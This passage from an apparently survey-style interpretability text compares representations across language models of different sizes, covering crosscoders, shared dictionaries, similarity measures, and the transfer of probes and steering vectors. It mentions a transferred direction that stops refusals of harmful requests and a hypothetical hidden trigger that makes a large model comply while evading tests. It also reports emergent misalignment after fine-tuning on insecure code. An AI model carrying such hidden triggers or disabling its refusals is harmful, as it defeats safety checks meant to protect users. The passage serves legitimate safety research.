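The 70% is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. Each feature in a small dictionary had between 8,192 and 131,072 possible partners, and the matching rule did not require the encoder and decoder to agree. A dictionary of 4,096 features also consists mostly of common features, which the theory predicts will be the most stable.

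The theory also offers an explanation of feature splitting. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, dogs and cats. If a dictionary has room for only one feature for this family, it learns a mixture that fires on every pet. With room for two, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn pets, dogs and cats separately, so the broad feature returns.

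Peng and colleagues found this pattern for texts that begin with the letter "a". The table shows how often the dictionary's feature for "a" fired on texts with four different beginnings.

| Features in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest one. So a dictionary's settings can cause it to miss a broad feature that the model still represents. Researchers who can't find a small model's feature in a large model should try dictionaries of several sizes before concluding that the large model lacks it.

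Peng and colleagues also compared the two models with each other. Of the 131,072 features in each of the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 (8%) had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.5. This overlap is low, but two dictionaries of that size for a single model might not overlap much either.

### Crosscoders

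A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary from both models at once, so researchers don't have to train two dictionaries and match them afterwards. It combines the activations of models A and B on the same text into a single score for each feature, but gives the feature a separate decoder direction in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures, to find differences that might matter for safety.

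The usual way to decide whether feature $i$ is shared is to compare the lengths of its two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

If the lengths are 3 and 1, $R_i$ is 0.75. A value near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to reconstructing both models, so researchers count it as shared. They treat a feature with a value near 1 as exclusive to A, and one with a value near 0 as exclusive to B.

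Training favours shared features because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the error more than a feature that helps to reconstruct only one. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average $R_i$ of only 0.89. Researchers using a standard crosscoder therefore have to choose a cut-off, because there is no clear boundary between shared and exclusive features.

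Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the *dedicated feature crosscoder* to counteract this bias. Before training, they reserve some features for A and some for B, and leave the rest shared. Each model's decoder can't use the features reserved for the other. A feature counts as exclusive if it belongs to a reserved group, so there is no cut-off to choose.

However, training tends to fill the reserved places even if the models differ very little. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. Their version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it labelled exclusive. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one.

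For real models, they added a check that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate an exclusive feature's direction. They then added the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated direction to the second's, and had another language model rate how similar the two models' answers were. Features from the reserved groups failed to transfer more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder did.

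The exclusive features included one in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for claims of American superiority. A failed transfer is good evidence that the models differ, though the linear map could also have caused the failure.

In either type of crosscoder, the proportion of features exclusive to one model is a poor measure of how much the two models have in common. The standard version is biased towards shared features, and in the dedicated version the researcher sets the proportion beforehand.

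### One dictionary for four models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features on four models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Because the models divide text into tokens differently ("1989" may be one token or two), they grouped each model's tokens until all four groups covered the same text, then read each model's activations at the last token of its group.

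Each model has its own encoder and decoder. To choose the active features for a piece of text, the models vote. If $a_m$ is the list of feature scores from model $m$'s encoder, the dictionary uses the $k = 128$ features with the largest totals in

$$\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}$$

Dividing by the length of each list gives the models equal influence. Without this step, Gemma had 93% of the influence because its activations are much larger. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone determines which features are used, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with a single model. Training reduces the error in reconstructing each model's activations, both from its own scores and from another model's scores.

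The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Ognev and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature's activations correlated between models. For comparison, they trained separate dictionaries and then matched their features, allowing several features to share the same match, which makes high correlations easier to achieve.

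| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries for different models, matched afterwards | 0.43 |
| Separate dictionaries for one model with two seeds, matched afterwards | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, each model choosing features alone | 0.79 |
| SharedSAE, all models choosing together | 0.90 |

SharedSAE's cross-model correlation is 1.8 times that of matching features after training. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds reach a correlation of only 0.77. This provides a baseline that earlier comparisons lacked, but it comes from one pair of dictionaries for one model. The drop to 0.43 across models suggests that differences between them cause a substantial part of the mismatch.

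### Does joint training find sharing or impose it?

SharedSAE's training rewards much of what the researchers later measure, since it pushes the models to choose the same features and give them similar scores. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report several controls.

The most informative test lets each model choose its features alone. SPARC, an earlier method for shared dictionaries, had a median correlation of 0.94 when the models chose together, but this fell to zero when they chose alone, largely because Gemma used far fewer features than the other models. SharedSAE's correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.79. For an average piece of text, 59 of the 128 features that each model chose alone were common to all four models. Shuffling features of similar frequency reduced this overlap to about 3.

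Other controls tested particular ways in which the sharing could be an artefact:

- **Training pressure.** Without the reward for reconstructing one model from another's scores, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 in an earlier version of the experiment. This reward therefore increases the agreement but doesn't account for most of it. The joint vote remained in place, however, and also encourages agreement.
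- **Training text.** On Wikipedia articles, which were not part of the dictionary's training data, the correlation was still 0.72 when each model chose alone.
- **Features that seem exclusive.** Ognev and colleagues examined 66 features that one model chose and whose scores appeared not to correlate with the others'. When they looked at the encoders' scores before any selection, 41 of these features turned out to be shared, and only 24 responded in a single model.
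- **Known concepts.** They made three artificial models with 512 planted concepts. The shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate dictionaries did, and recovery collapsed in a control without sharing.
- **New models.** They trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The new model's features correlated with those of the others as strongly as in full joint training.

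These controls show that the voting procedure does not create all of the agreement. They are less effective against the concern, which also applies to probes, that an encoder can learn to detect a property the model carries information about but doesn't represent as a separate feature. The result for new models shows that an encoder can learn to predict the other models' features, which could happen even if the new model doesn't represent those features separately.

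The features common to all four models account for much of what is in the activations. The decoders explained 72.5% of the variance using only the features selected in all four models, about 59 per piece of text, compared with 74.6% using the same number of each model's own strongest features.

Joint training probably both finds features the models share and imposes some of the agreement between them. Dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds agree little, which shows that several dictionaries can fit one model's activations well. Joint training makes all four models use the same one. That dictionary would not fit them all so well if the models had little in common, but a different one might have fitted equally well. Training a shared dictionary on models that differ only in their seed would show how much agreement to expect from near-identical models, and including a network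 with random weights would show how much agreement the method can impose.

### Models of different sizes

The four models in SharedSAE and those that Ognev and colleagues added later all have about 1 to 2 billion parameters. The results are evidence that models from different developers can share a dictionary, but Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested larger models.

If one model is much larger, it may represent many properties that the small one doesn't, and only the large model would contribute to selecting these for the dictionary. Selection would then tend to favor properties that both models represent, so the dictionary could look well shared while leaving out much of what is new in the large model. Explained variance might not reveal this, because rare features contribute little to it.

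The choice of layer matters less than one might expect. The main experiment used activations from about 85% of the way through each model, where features might be similar only because the models predict similar next words. But in an earlier version of the experiment, one model's activations were slightly easier to reconstruct from another's halfway through the models than at the late layers.

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) describe a related system that covers a somewhat wider range of model sizes. It connects models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to a shared 3,072-dimensional space, each through its own pair of linear adapters. They trained the space on four models, froze it, and then added OLMo-2-7B by fitting only its adapters. Probes trained on the first four models worked almost as well on OLMo, and one sparse dictionary could serve all the connected models.

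But Kim and colleagues first excluded any model whose activations a linear map could not match to Llama's, so their success isn't evidence of how common compatibility is. OLMo, the largest model, also lost the most information. The common space preserved 73% of the variance in its activations, compared with about 97% for each of the other models when that model was added later. This is probably because OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than the common space can hold.

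To measure the effect of size, researchers would need several sizes of one model family, with several seeds of each. They could train dictionaries with the same settings on all of these models, then compare the match rate between sizes with the match rate between seeds of the same size. Pythia would be a good place to start, since it has nine seeds for each of its smaller sizes.

### The same feature with different uses

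Two models may use their matched features differently even if the features fire on exactly the same inputs. SharedSAE provides some of the best evidence on whether they do, because Ognev and colleagues also tested the causal effects of matched features.

Researchers wrote four descriptions of each of 90 features, one per model, basing each description only on the text that activated the feature in that model. For 88 of the features, all four descriptions named the same concept. The researchers then added each feature's direction to the models' activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. For a typical feature, the lists from two models overlapped by only 19%.

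The words whose scores were raised by matched features overlapped well above the level for mismatched features, which had no overlap. This measure underestimates the similarity because it treats translations as different words. For example, a feature for rock layers raised the scores of English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. But some of the disagreement was real, since other measures of what the features do also correlated only moderately between models.

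Some features had no useful effect on what the models wrote. Strengthening a feature for rock layers made all four models write more about geology, but strengthening one that detects the names of months never made any of them write about months. Correlations between activations can show that features detect the same property of the input, but not whether strengthening them produces that property in the output.

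A shared feature is at most one part of a shared mechanism. Suppose a small and a large model both have a feature for "this name has already occurred" that fires on the second "John". Duplicate token heads might produce it in one model and induction heads in the other. One model might use it to steer attention away from "John", while the other uses it mainly to predict whether a pronoun should come next.

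A matched feature gives researchers a specific variable to test by causal abstraction. They can replace its value in each model with the value from a sentence in which the name is new. They then check whether both models become more likely to answer "John". If only one does, the models share the feature but use it differently.

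## Comparing whole activation spaces and moving directions between models

Matching features requires a dictionary for each model, and even two dictionaries for the same model can contain different features. Researchers can avoid this problem by working directly with activations. They either score how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, or fit a map from one model's activations to the other's and test which directions still work after being moved. Both approaches can handle models of different widths and don't require tracing a circuit first.

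### Two ways to score similarity

Suppose we run two models on the same $n$ inputs and record one vector per input from a layer of each. We put the vectors in the rows of two tables and subtract each column's average, which gives $X$ and $Y$. A common global measure of their similarity is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), whose linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

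The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

A common local measure is the share of *mutual nearest neighbours* (mKNN). If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first model, and $N_Y(i)$ is the same for the second, then

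$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

This measure depends on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

The two measures can give completely different results. In this example, three imaginary models represent each word by a single number, so linear CKA is the squared correlation.

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
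| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| car | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| bus | 11 | 21 | 13 |
| May | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| June | 21 | 11 | 20 |

Whether A is more like B or C depends on whether we use mKNN or CKA. With $k=1$, every word has the same nearest neighbour in A and B, so their mKNN is 1. But B puts the months between the animals and the vehicles, and their CKA is only 0.25. A and C put the words in the same order and have a CKA of 0.92, but only "dog" and "June" have the same nearest neighbour in both, so their mKNN is 0.33.

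### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. As evidence, they reported that more capable language models had higher similarity scores with vision models, measured on images and their captions. Because the hypothesis is about convergence among capable models, it supports inferences between two large models more directly than inferences from a small model to a large one.

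Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can inflate its similarity scores. One reason is width. With many dimensions and few inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated representations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score when the inputs are randomly paired:

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1}$$

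Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the effective numbers of directions along which each model's activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, two models that each vary equally along 128 directions would have an average CKA of 0.13 by chance, and two that vary along 512 would have 0.50. The chance level of mKNN is $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 for ten neighbours, however wide the models are.

The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance in the deeper models.

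Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs so that captions no longer go with their own images. Use the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this with many shuffles, and choose a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
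4. Report $\max\big(0, (T-\tau)/(1-\tau)\big)$.

The correction can change which pair of models looks more similar. A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.22.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they describe the global trend as having largely disappeared. For mKNN, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are close neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

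In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison mixes two differences, because CKA is global and depends on distances, while mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are related. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that the two models' trees shared. This overlap also rose with model size after the shuffling correction.

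They then required the distances to agree as well, at both scales. In one version, a shared link counted for only about 0.4 if its length differed by 10% between the models. This reduced the average local score to 39% of its original value and the average global score to 35%. As the requirement became stricter, the scores rose less with model size. They concluded that larger models agree more about which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less about the distances between them.

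Shi and colleagues dispute parts of both accounts. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared links in the models they studied. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats mKNN with $k=1$. They also argue that the shuffling correction can create or reverse a trend when researchers use the highest score over all layers, because the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores. Among the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in CKA. It is therefore still unclear whether global geometry converges.

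The number of inputs also affects mKNN. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, in which mKNN collapsed on larger sets of inputs. They attribute at least part of the collapse to the much finer distinctions that a larger set requires, since ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million.

Even if the hypothesis is right, a high similarity score is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Suppose two models' activations vary equally along 1,000 directions, and the models agree on 999 of them and are unrelated on the last. Their CKA is 0.999, even if the last direction controls the behaviour a researcher cares about.

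### Fitting a map between two models

*Stitching* tests whether one model can use another's activations. Researchers run an input through the early layers of one model, convert the activations with a simple fitted map, and pass the result to the later layers of the other. If the combined model still works, the later layers can use what the early layers computed. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that the result depends on the type of map and where researchers insert it.

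Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched small and large language models from the same family. They trained two affine maps together, one up from the small model A to the large model B and one down from B to A:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow$$

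An affine map is a linear map plus a constant offset. For activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ at the same token, training minimised

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = {} & \|T_\uparrow(h_A)-h_B\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(h_B)-h_A\|^2 \\ & + \alpha\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A))-h_A\|^2 + \alpha\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B))-h_B\|^2\end{aligned}$$

up to a constant that averages each error over its dimensions. The first line rewards each map for predicting the other model's activations. The second rewards the two maps for undoing each other, with a weight of $\alpha$.

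The table shows the error in predicting the next token. The percentages compare each combined model with the model that supplied its later layers.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

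Chen and colleagues consider these results close enough to the originals to support weak universality, and suggest that the smaller model limits what the combination can do. That explanation fits the GPT-2 result, where the small model's early layers and the medium model's later layers together did as well as the small model alone. But in Pythia and Gemma, the combination did worse than the small model alone, so some of the loss came from the move between models. For Gemma, the error rose by 0.92, which means the combined model typically gave the correct token about 40% as much probability as the 9B model did.

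Mapping the large model's activations down and back up did less damage, raising its error by 1.4% in GPT-2, 4.7% in Pythia and 13% in Gemma. This shows that most of the information the large model uses fits into a narrower space. The test doesn't use the small model's layers, so it is only indirect evidence that the small model represents the same things.

### Moving probes, steering vectors and dictionaries

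A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often find it by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text, such as English, from the average on another, such as French. The map's offset cancels out because the steering vector is a difference between activations, so $v$ becomes $P_\uparrow v$ in the larger model.

A probe has to be mapped between models differently from a direction that is added to activations. The probe calculates a score $w^\top h_A$ from the small model's activations, so researchers map the large model's activations down before applying it. Apart from a constant, this is the same as using the vector $P_\downarrow^\top w$ in the large model. If the large model stores a quantity at twice the size that the small model does, a step of 1 in the small model corresponds to a step of 2 in the large one,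 but a probe weight of 1 corresponds to a weight of 0.5.

Transferring a sparse autoencoder's dictionary requires both maps. Chen and colleagues mapped the large model's activations down, reconstructed them with the small model's dictionary, and mapped the result up. Every feature direction in the new dictionary is an output of $P_\uparrow$, so the features span no more dimensions than the small model has. Gemma 2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 9B has 3,584, which leaves at least 1,280 dimensions outside the span of the transferred features.

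The transferred dictionaries were better than random ones but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the large model. They were more useful as a starting point for training. A dictionary for Pythia-160M that started from the transferred one explained about 90% of the variance after 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch, even counting the computation for the maps.

Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and applied to the larger Pythia model's mapped activations was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model.

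Steering was less reliable. Chen and colleagues took directions that make one Gemma model answer in another European language and moved them to the other Gemma model. The transferred direction worked about as well as one found in the receiving model for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few cases in between. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

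Chen and colleagues also tested which features transfer well. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, for example from "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" to "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a feature that fires on the last comma of a list as structural, because it is active in both sentences, and a feature for food as semantic, because it is active only in the first. Between GPT-2 small and medium, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. If so, a map from a small model will miss many of the concepts that are new in the large one.

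### From small models to much larger ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that an affine map should connect any two models that share a tokenizer and training data, because each model represents a different subspace of one universal set of features. To test this, they found a direction in Gemma 2B that stops the model from refusing harmful requests and mapped it to Gemma 9B. It had much the same effect there as a direction found in the 9B model itself. The effects of transferred and native directions were also highly correlated on most of a set of multiple-choice behaviour tests.

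These results are harder to interpret because Bello and colleagues added the map's offset to the steering vector, although the offset should cancel out. Part of what they added to the large model was therefore the same whichever direction they started from. Mapping a vector of zeros would show how much of the effect came from the offset alone.

Their other evidence, a comparison of two dictionaries, is much weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map that predicts each feature direction in a 16,384-feature dictionary for the 2B Gemma model from the feature with the same number in a dictionary of the same size for the 9B model. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. But features are numbered arbitrarily, so there was little reason to expect those with the same number to match. If each direction in the 2B dictionary has length 1, as is usual, a map with 3,584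 inputs would have an error of about $\sqrt{16{,}384-3{,}584} \approx 113$ even if the two dictionaries were unrelated. The random matrices may have had a larger error only because their entries were larger. The fit is therefore no better than chance, and the case for the hypothesis rests on the steering experiments.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map between two models' unembedding vectors for 100,000 tokens, instead of between their hidden activations. A language model uses a token's unembedding vector to calculate that token's score from the final activations. Lee and colleagues used the map to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The steering vectors were for behaviours such as flattering the user and refusing requests. Because the map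 was fitted without activations, it is unlikely to have learned how to produce these behaviours from its training data.

They also found that most models in the same family arrange their tokens similarly, but Gemma 2 models do not. Bello and colleagues could still steer Gemma 9B with directions from Gemma 2B, so models may share usable directions in their middle layers even if they arrange their tokens differently.

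Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a much wider range of sizes. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often interrupt it with "Wait" to check something. Vitenko trained two tools on Qwen3-1.7B, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. The steering direction came from 35 places in a single solution, all just before the model began to doubt its work:

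1. At each place, the first tool described the activation and predicted what the model would write next.
2. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the model carried on with the solution.
3. The second tool rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and Vitenko subtracted the original from the edited one.
4. The direction was the average of the 35 differences, after scaling each to the same length.

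Adding this direction at paragraph breaks made the model check its work less often and write shorter solutions. Vitenko then fitted affine maps from the 1.7B model to larger Qwen3 models, used them to move the direction, and tuned its strength for each model. The table shows the results on 400 mathematics questions.

| | 1.7B | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text saved by the 1.7B model's direction | 30.2% | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
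| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Text saved by a random direction sent through the same map | – | −6.6% | −7.2% | −3.5% |
| Text saved by a direction found in the larger model | – | 26.7% | 25.9% | – |

The random directions made the solutions longer, so neither the map nor the size of the push explains why the transferred direction shortened them. (The random result for the 235B model comes from a separate set of questions.) The direction found in each larger model was the average difference between activations before ordinary paragraphs and activations before paragraphs that start with "Wait", so the last row compares different ways of finding a direction as well as different models. The transferred direction also reduced accuracy on hard competition problems by 3 to 7 percentage points in every model. It may have suppressed useful checks along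 with useless ones, but Vitenko's experiments do not rule out other causes.

This is the best evidence so far that a direction from a small model can control a much larger one. It covers one behaviour in one model family, Qwen3, whose models share a tokenizer.

### Reading a larger model with a small model's tools

Vitenko's attempt to read the larger models only partly succeeded. When the tools for the 1.7B model described and rebuilt that model's own activations, they explained 0.632 of the variance. With activations mapped from the larger models, this fell to 0.334 for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B model.

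Most of the shortfall is roughly what we would expect from combining two imperfect steps, and the maps were not the main reason for it. Mapping the activations down and up without putting them into words preserved 0.584 of the variance for the 8B model and 0.686 for the 30B model. Multiplying these by 0.632 gives 0.37 and 0.43, slightly above the actual results.

A more revealing test was whether the descriptions contained anything specific to the larger model. Vitenko gave both models the same text and found places where one was more likely than the other to start doubting. Differences between the descriptions of their activations correlated only weakly with these differences in likelihood (0.07 to 0.19). The descriptions were mostly about the text, which both models had read. So a small model's tool can produce plausible descriptions of a large model's activations while revealing little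 about what the large model will do.

Probes are narrower in scope, since each reads only one property. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. These models are similar in size but come from different developers, so the results are about differences between model families. The researchers fitted maps between the models on Wikipedia sentences, then used them to move directions for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment.

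The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and did worse than the corresponding probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The probes' advantage is partly due to the scale used to measure their performance. The receiving models' own probes were nearly perfect, and the scale compresses differences near the top. On a scale that corrects for this, the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79%. The maps also fitted the test texts less well than they fitted ordinary sentences, which may account for some of the loss in steering.

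Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a property was not the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference between average activations. A probe can rely on anything that correlates with truthfulness, including signals that later layers hardly use. Successful probes in both models therefore show that both carry some information about the property, but not that either uses it.

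### What a transferred direction shows

A direction that changes behaviour in the same way in both models is evidence that they share a *causal handle*, a place where an intervention has a predictable effect on later layers. It is not evidence that they perform the same steps before or after that point. Similarly, pressing the accelerator speeds up both a petrol car and an electric car, even though their motors work differently.

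A direction can have different effects in different models. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that makes a later attention head attend more to the start of the text, which in effect switches the head off. When they moved the feature to GPT-2 medium, it still did this to one head, but they also saw it have the opposite effect, which they found mysterious. A researcher who tested only for the first effect would have concluded that the feature played the same role in both models.

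Steering can also push activations to values that they rarely or never have on ordinary text, and the model may then respond through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. To find out whether the larger model uses the direction when it isn't steered, researchers can ablate the direction on ordinary inputs or test it with interchange interventions. Vitenko's direction makes models check their work less, but this doesn't show that the direction normally controls whether the larger models check.

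The fitted map may also create the match it is supposed to detect. Unrestricted maps can make almost any two networks agree. Affine maps are much more limited, but they can still learn something that was in neither model. In experiments on classifiers, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that a stitching layer used patterns that neither model had encountered. This is a particular risk when researchers train the map to do well on the task. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the map to match the second model's activations directly, as Chen, Bello and Vitenko all did.

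Results also depend on whether the move is from the smaller model to the larger one or the reverse. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), stitching measures how much information about the task one representation adds to another, given a particular class of maps, and the result can change when the two models are swapped. In Gemma, moving from the smaller model to the larger one raised the error by 39%, while the reverse raised it by only 8%. A researcher who wants to apply findings from a small model to a large one therefore has to test the move in that direction.

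Several controls can show whether a transferred direction's effect comes from the models or from the map.

| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Fit the map on text unrelated to the behaviour | The map learned the behaviour from its training data |
| Send random directions through the same map | Any push of that size has the effect |
| Send steering vectors for other behaviours through the map | Any meaningful direction has the effect |
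| Fit a map from an untrained copy of the small model | The match comes only from both models processing the same text |
| Compare with a direction found in the large model, at the same side effect | The transferred direction works only because it is much stronger |

Random directions are the easiest of these controls to pass, because most directions in a large model have no specific effect. Steering vectors for other behaviours are a harder test. If a direction for answering in French also shortened mathematical solutions, shorter solutions would not be evidence that the two models share a direction that controls checking.

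Even if a transferred direction passes every control, the large model may also control the same behaviour in other ways. If the offset is left out, an affine map from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B can only produce directions within a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions, while the larger model's activation space has 3,584. Researchers would have to search the large model itself to find any directions outside that subspace that also control the behaviour.

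## What a safety claim about a large model needs

A direction that works in both a small and a large model gives researchers one place to intervene in the large model. Whether that is enough depends on what they want to claim about the large model. People try to extend four claims from small models to large ones, and each requires the models to be alike in a different way.

| Claim about the large model | What the models have to share | What may differ |
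|---|---|---|
| It contains the small model's mechanism | An algorithm, at a stated grain, that responds to interventions in the same way | The number of heads, their layers, the directions they use |
| It contains no harmful mechanism of some type | Nothing they could share is enough | – |
| An intervention or detector will work on it | For an intervention, a causal handle; for a detector, a signal that goes with the property | The steps before and after that point |
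| A research method will work on it | Whatever the method relies on, such as linear encoding | The mechanism itself |

A safety claim about a large model needs separate evidence that its interventions work and that its detectors work. For example, Vitenko's direction steered the larger Qwen3 models well, but the tools for reading those models did much worse.

The claim about methods requires the least, because a method can work on a large model even if that model shares no mechanism with the small ones, as activation patching did on Chinchilla.

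### Why absence is the hardest claim

Suppose a small model refuses dangerous requests through mechanism A. A larger model has A too, but also has mechanism B, which makes it comply when a request contains some unusual phrase. Every test for A succeeds on the larger model, and a researcher who runs only those tests will not find B.

Testing behaviour helps only if B acts often enough. If it acts on one request in 10,000, a researcher who tries 1,000 random requests has about a 90% chance of missing it. They would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If B acts only on a phrase that never comes up in ordinary requests, even 30,000 of them won't reveal it.

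Inferring from a more capable model to a less capable one is safer than the reverse. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers compare a new model with ones they have already evaluated, for example by checking whether it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks. If it does, the earlier model provides a rough upper limit on the new model's risk. A small model provides no such limit for a large one. Anthropic (2026) lists "Experience with prior models" among the evidence in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, but a prior model isn't necessarily a smaller one.

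### Emergent misalignment at different sizes

A finding that small models lack *emergent misalignment* would have misled people about larger ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced this in GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two random seeds. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model counted as showing the effect if the copy trained on insecure code gave significantly worse answers than the other.

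Only two open models showed the effect with both seeds, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B. Three more showed it with one seed. The other seven, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, never did. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, or 0.90 when the fine-tuning data was medical. A researcher who had tried insecure code only on the smaller models could easily have concluded that it was harmless.

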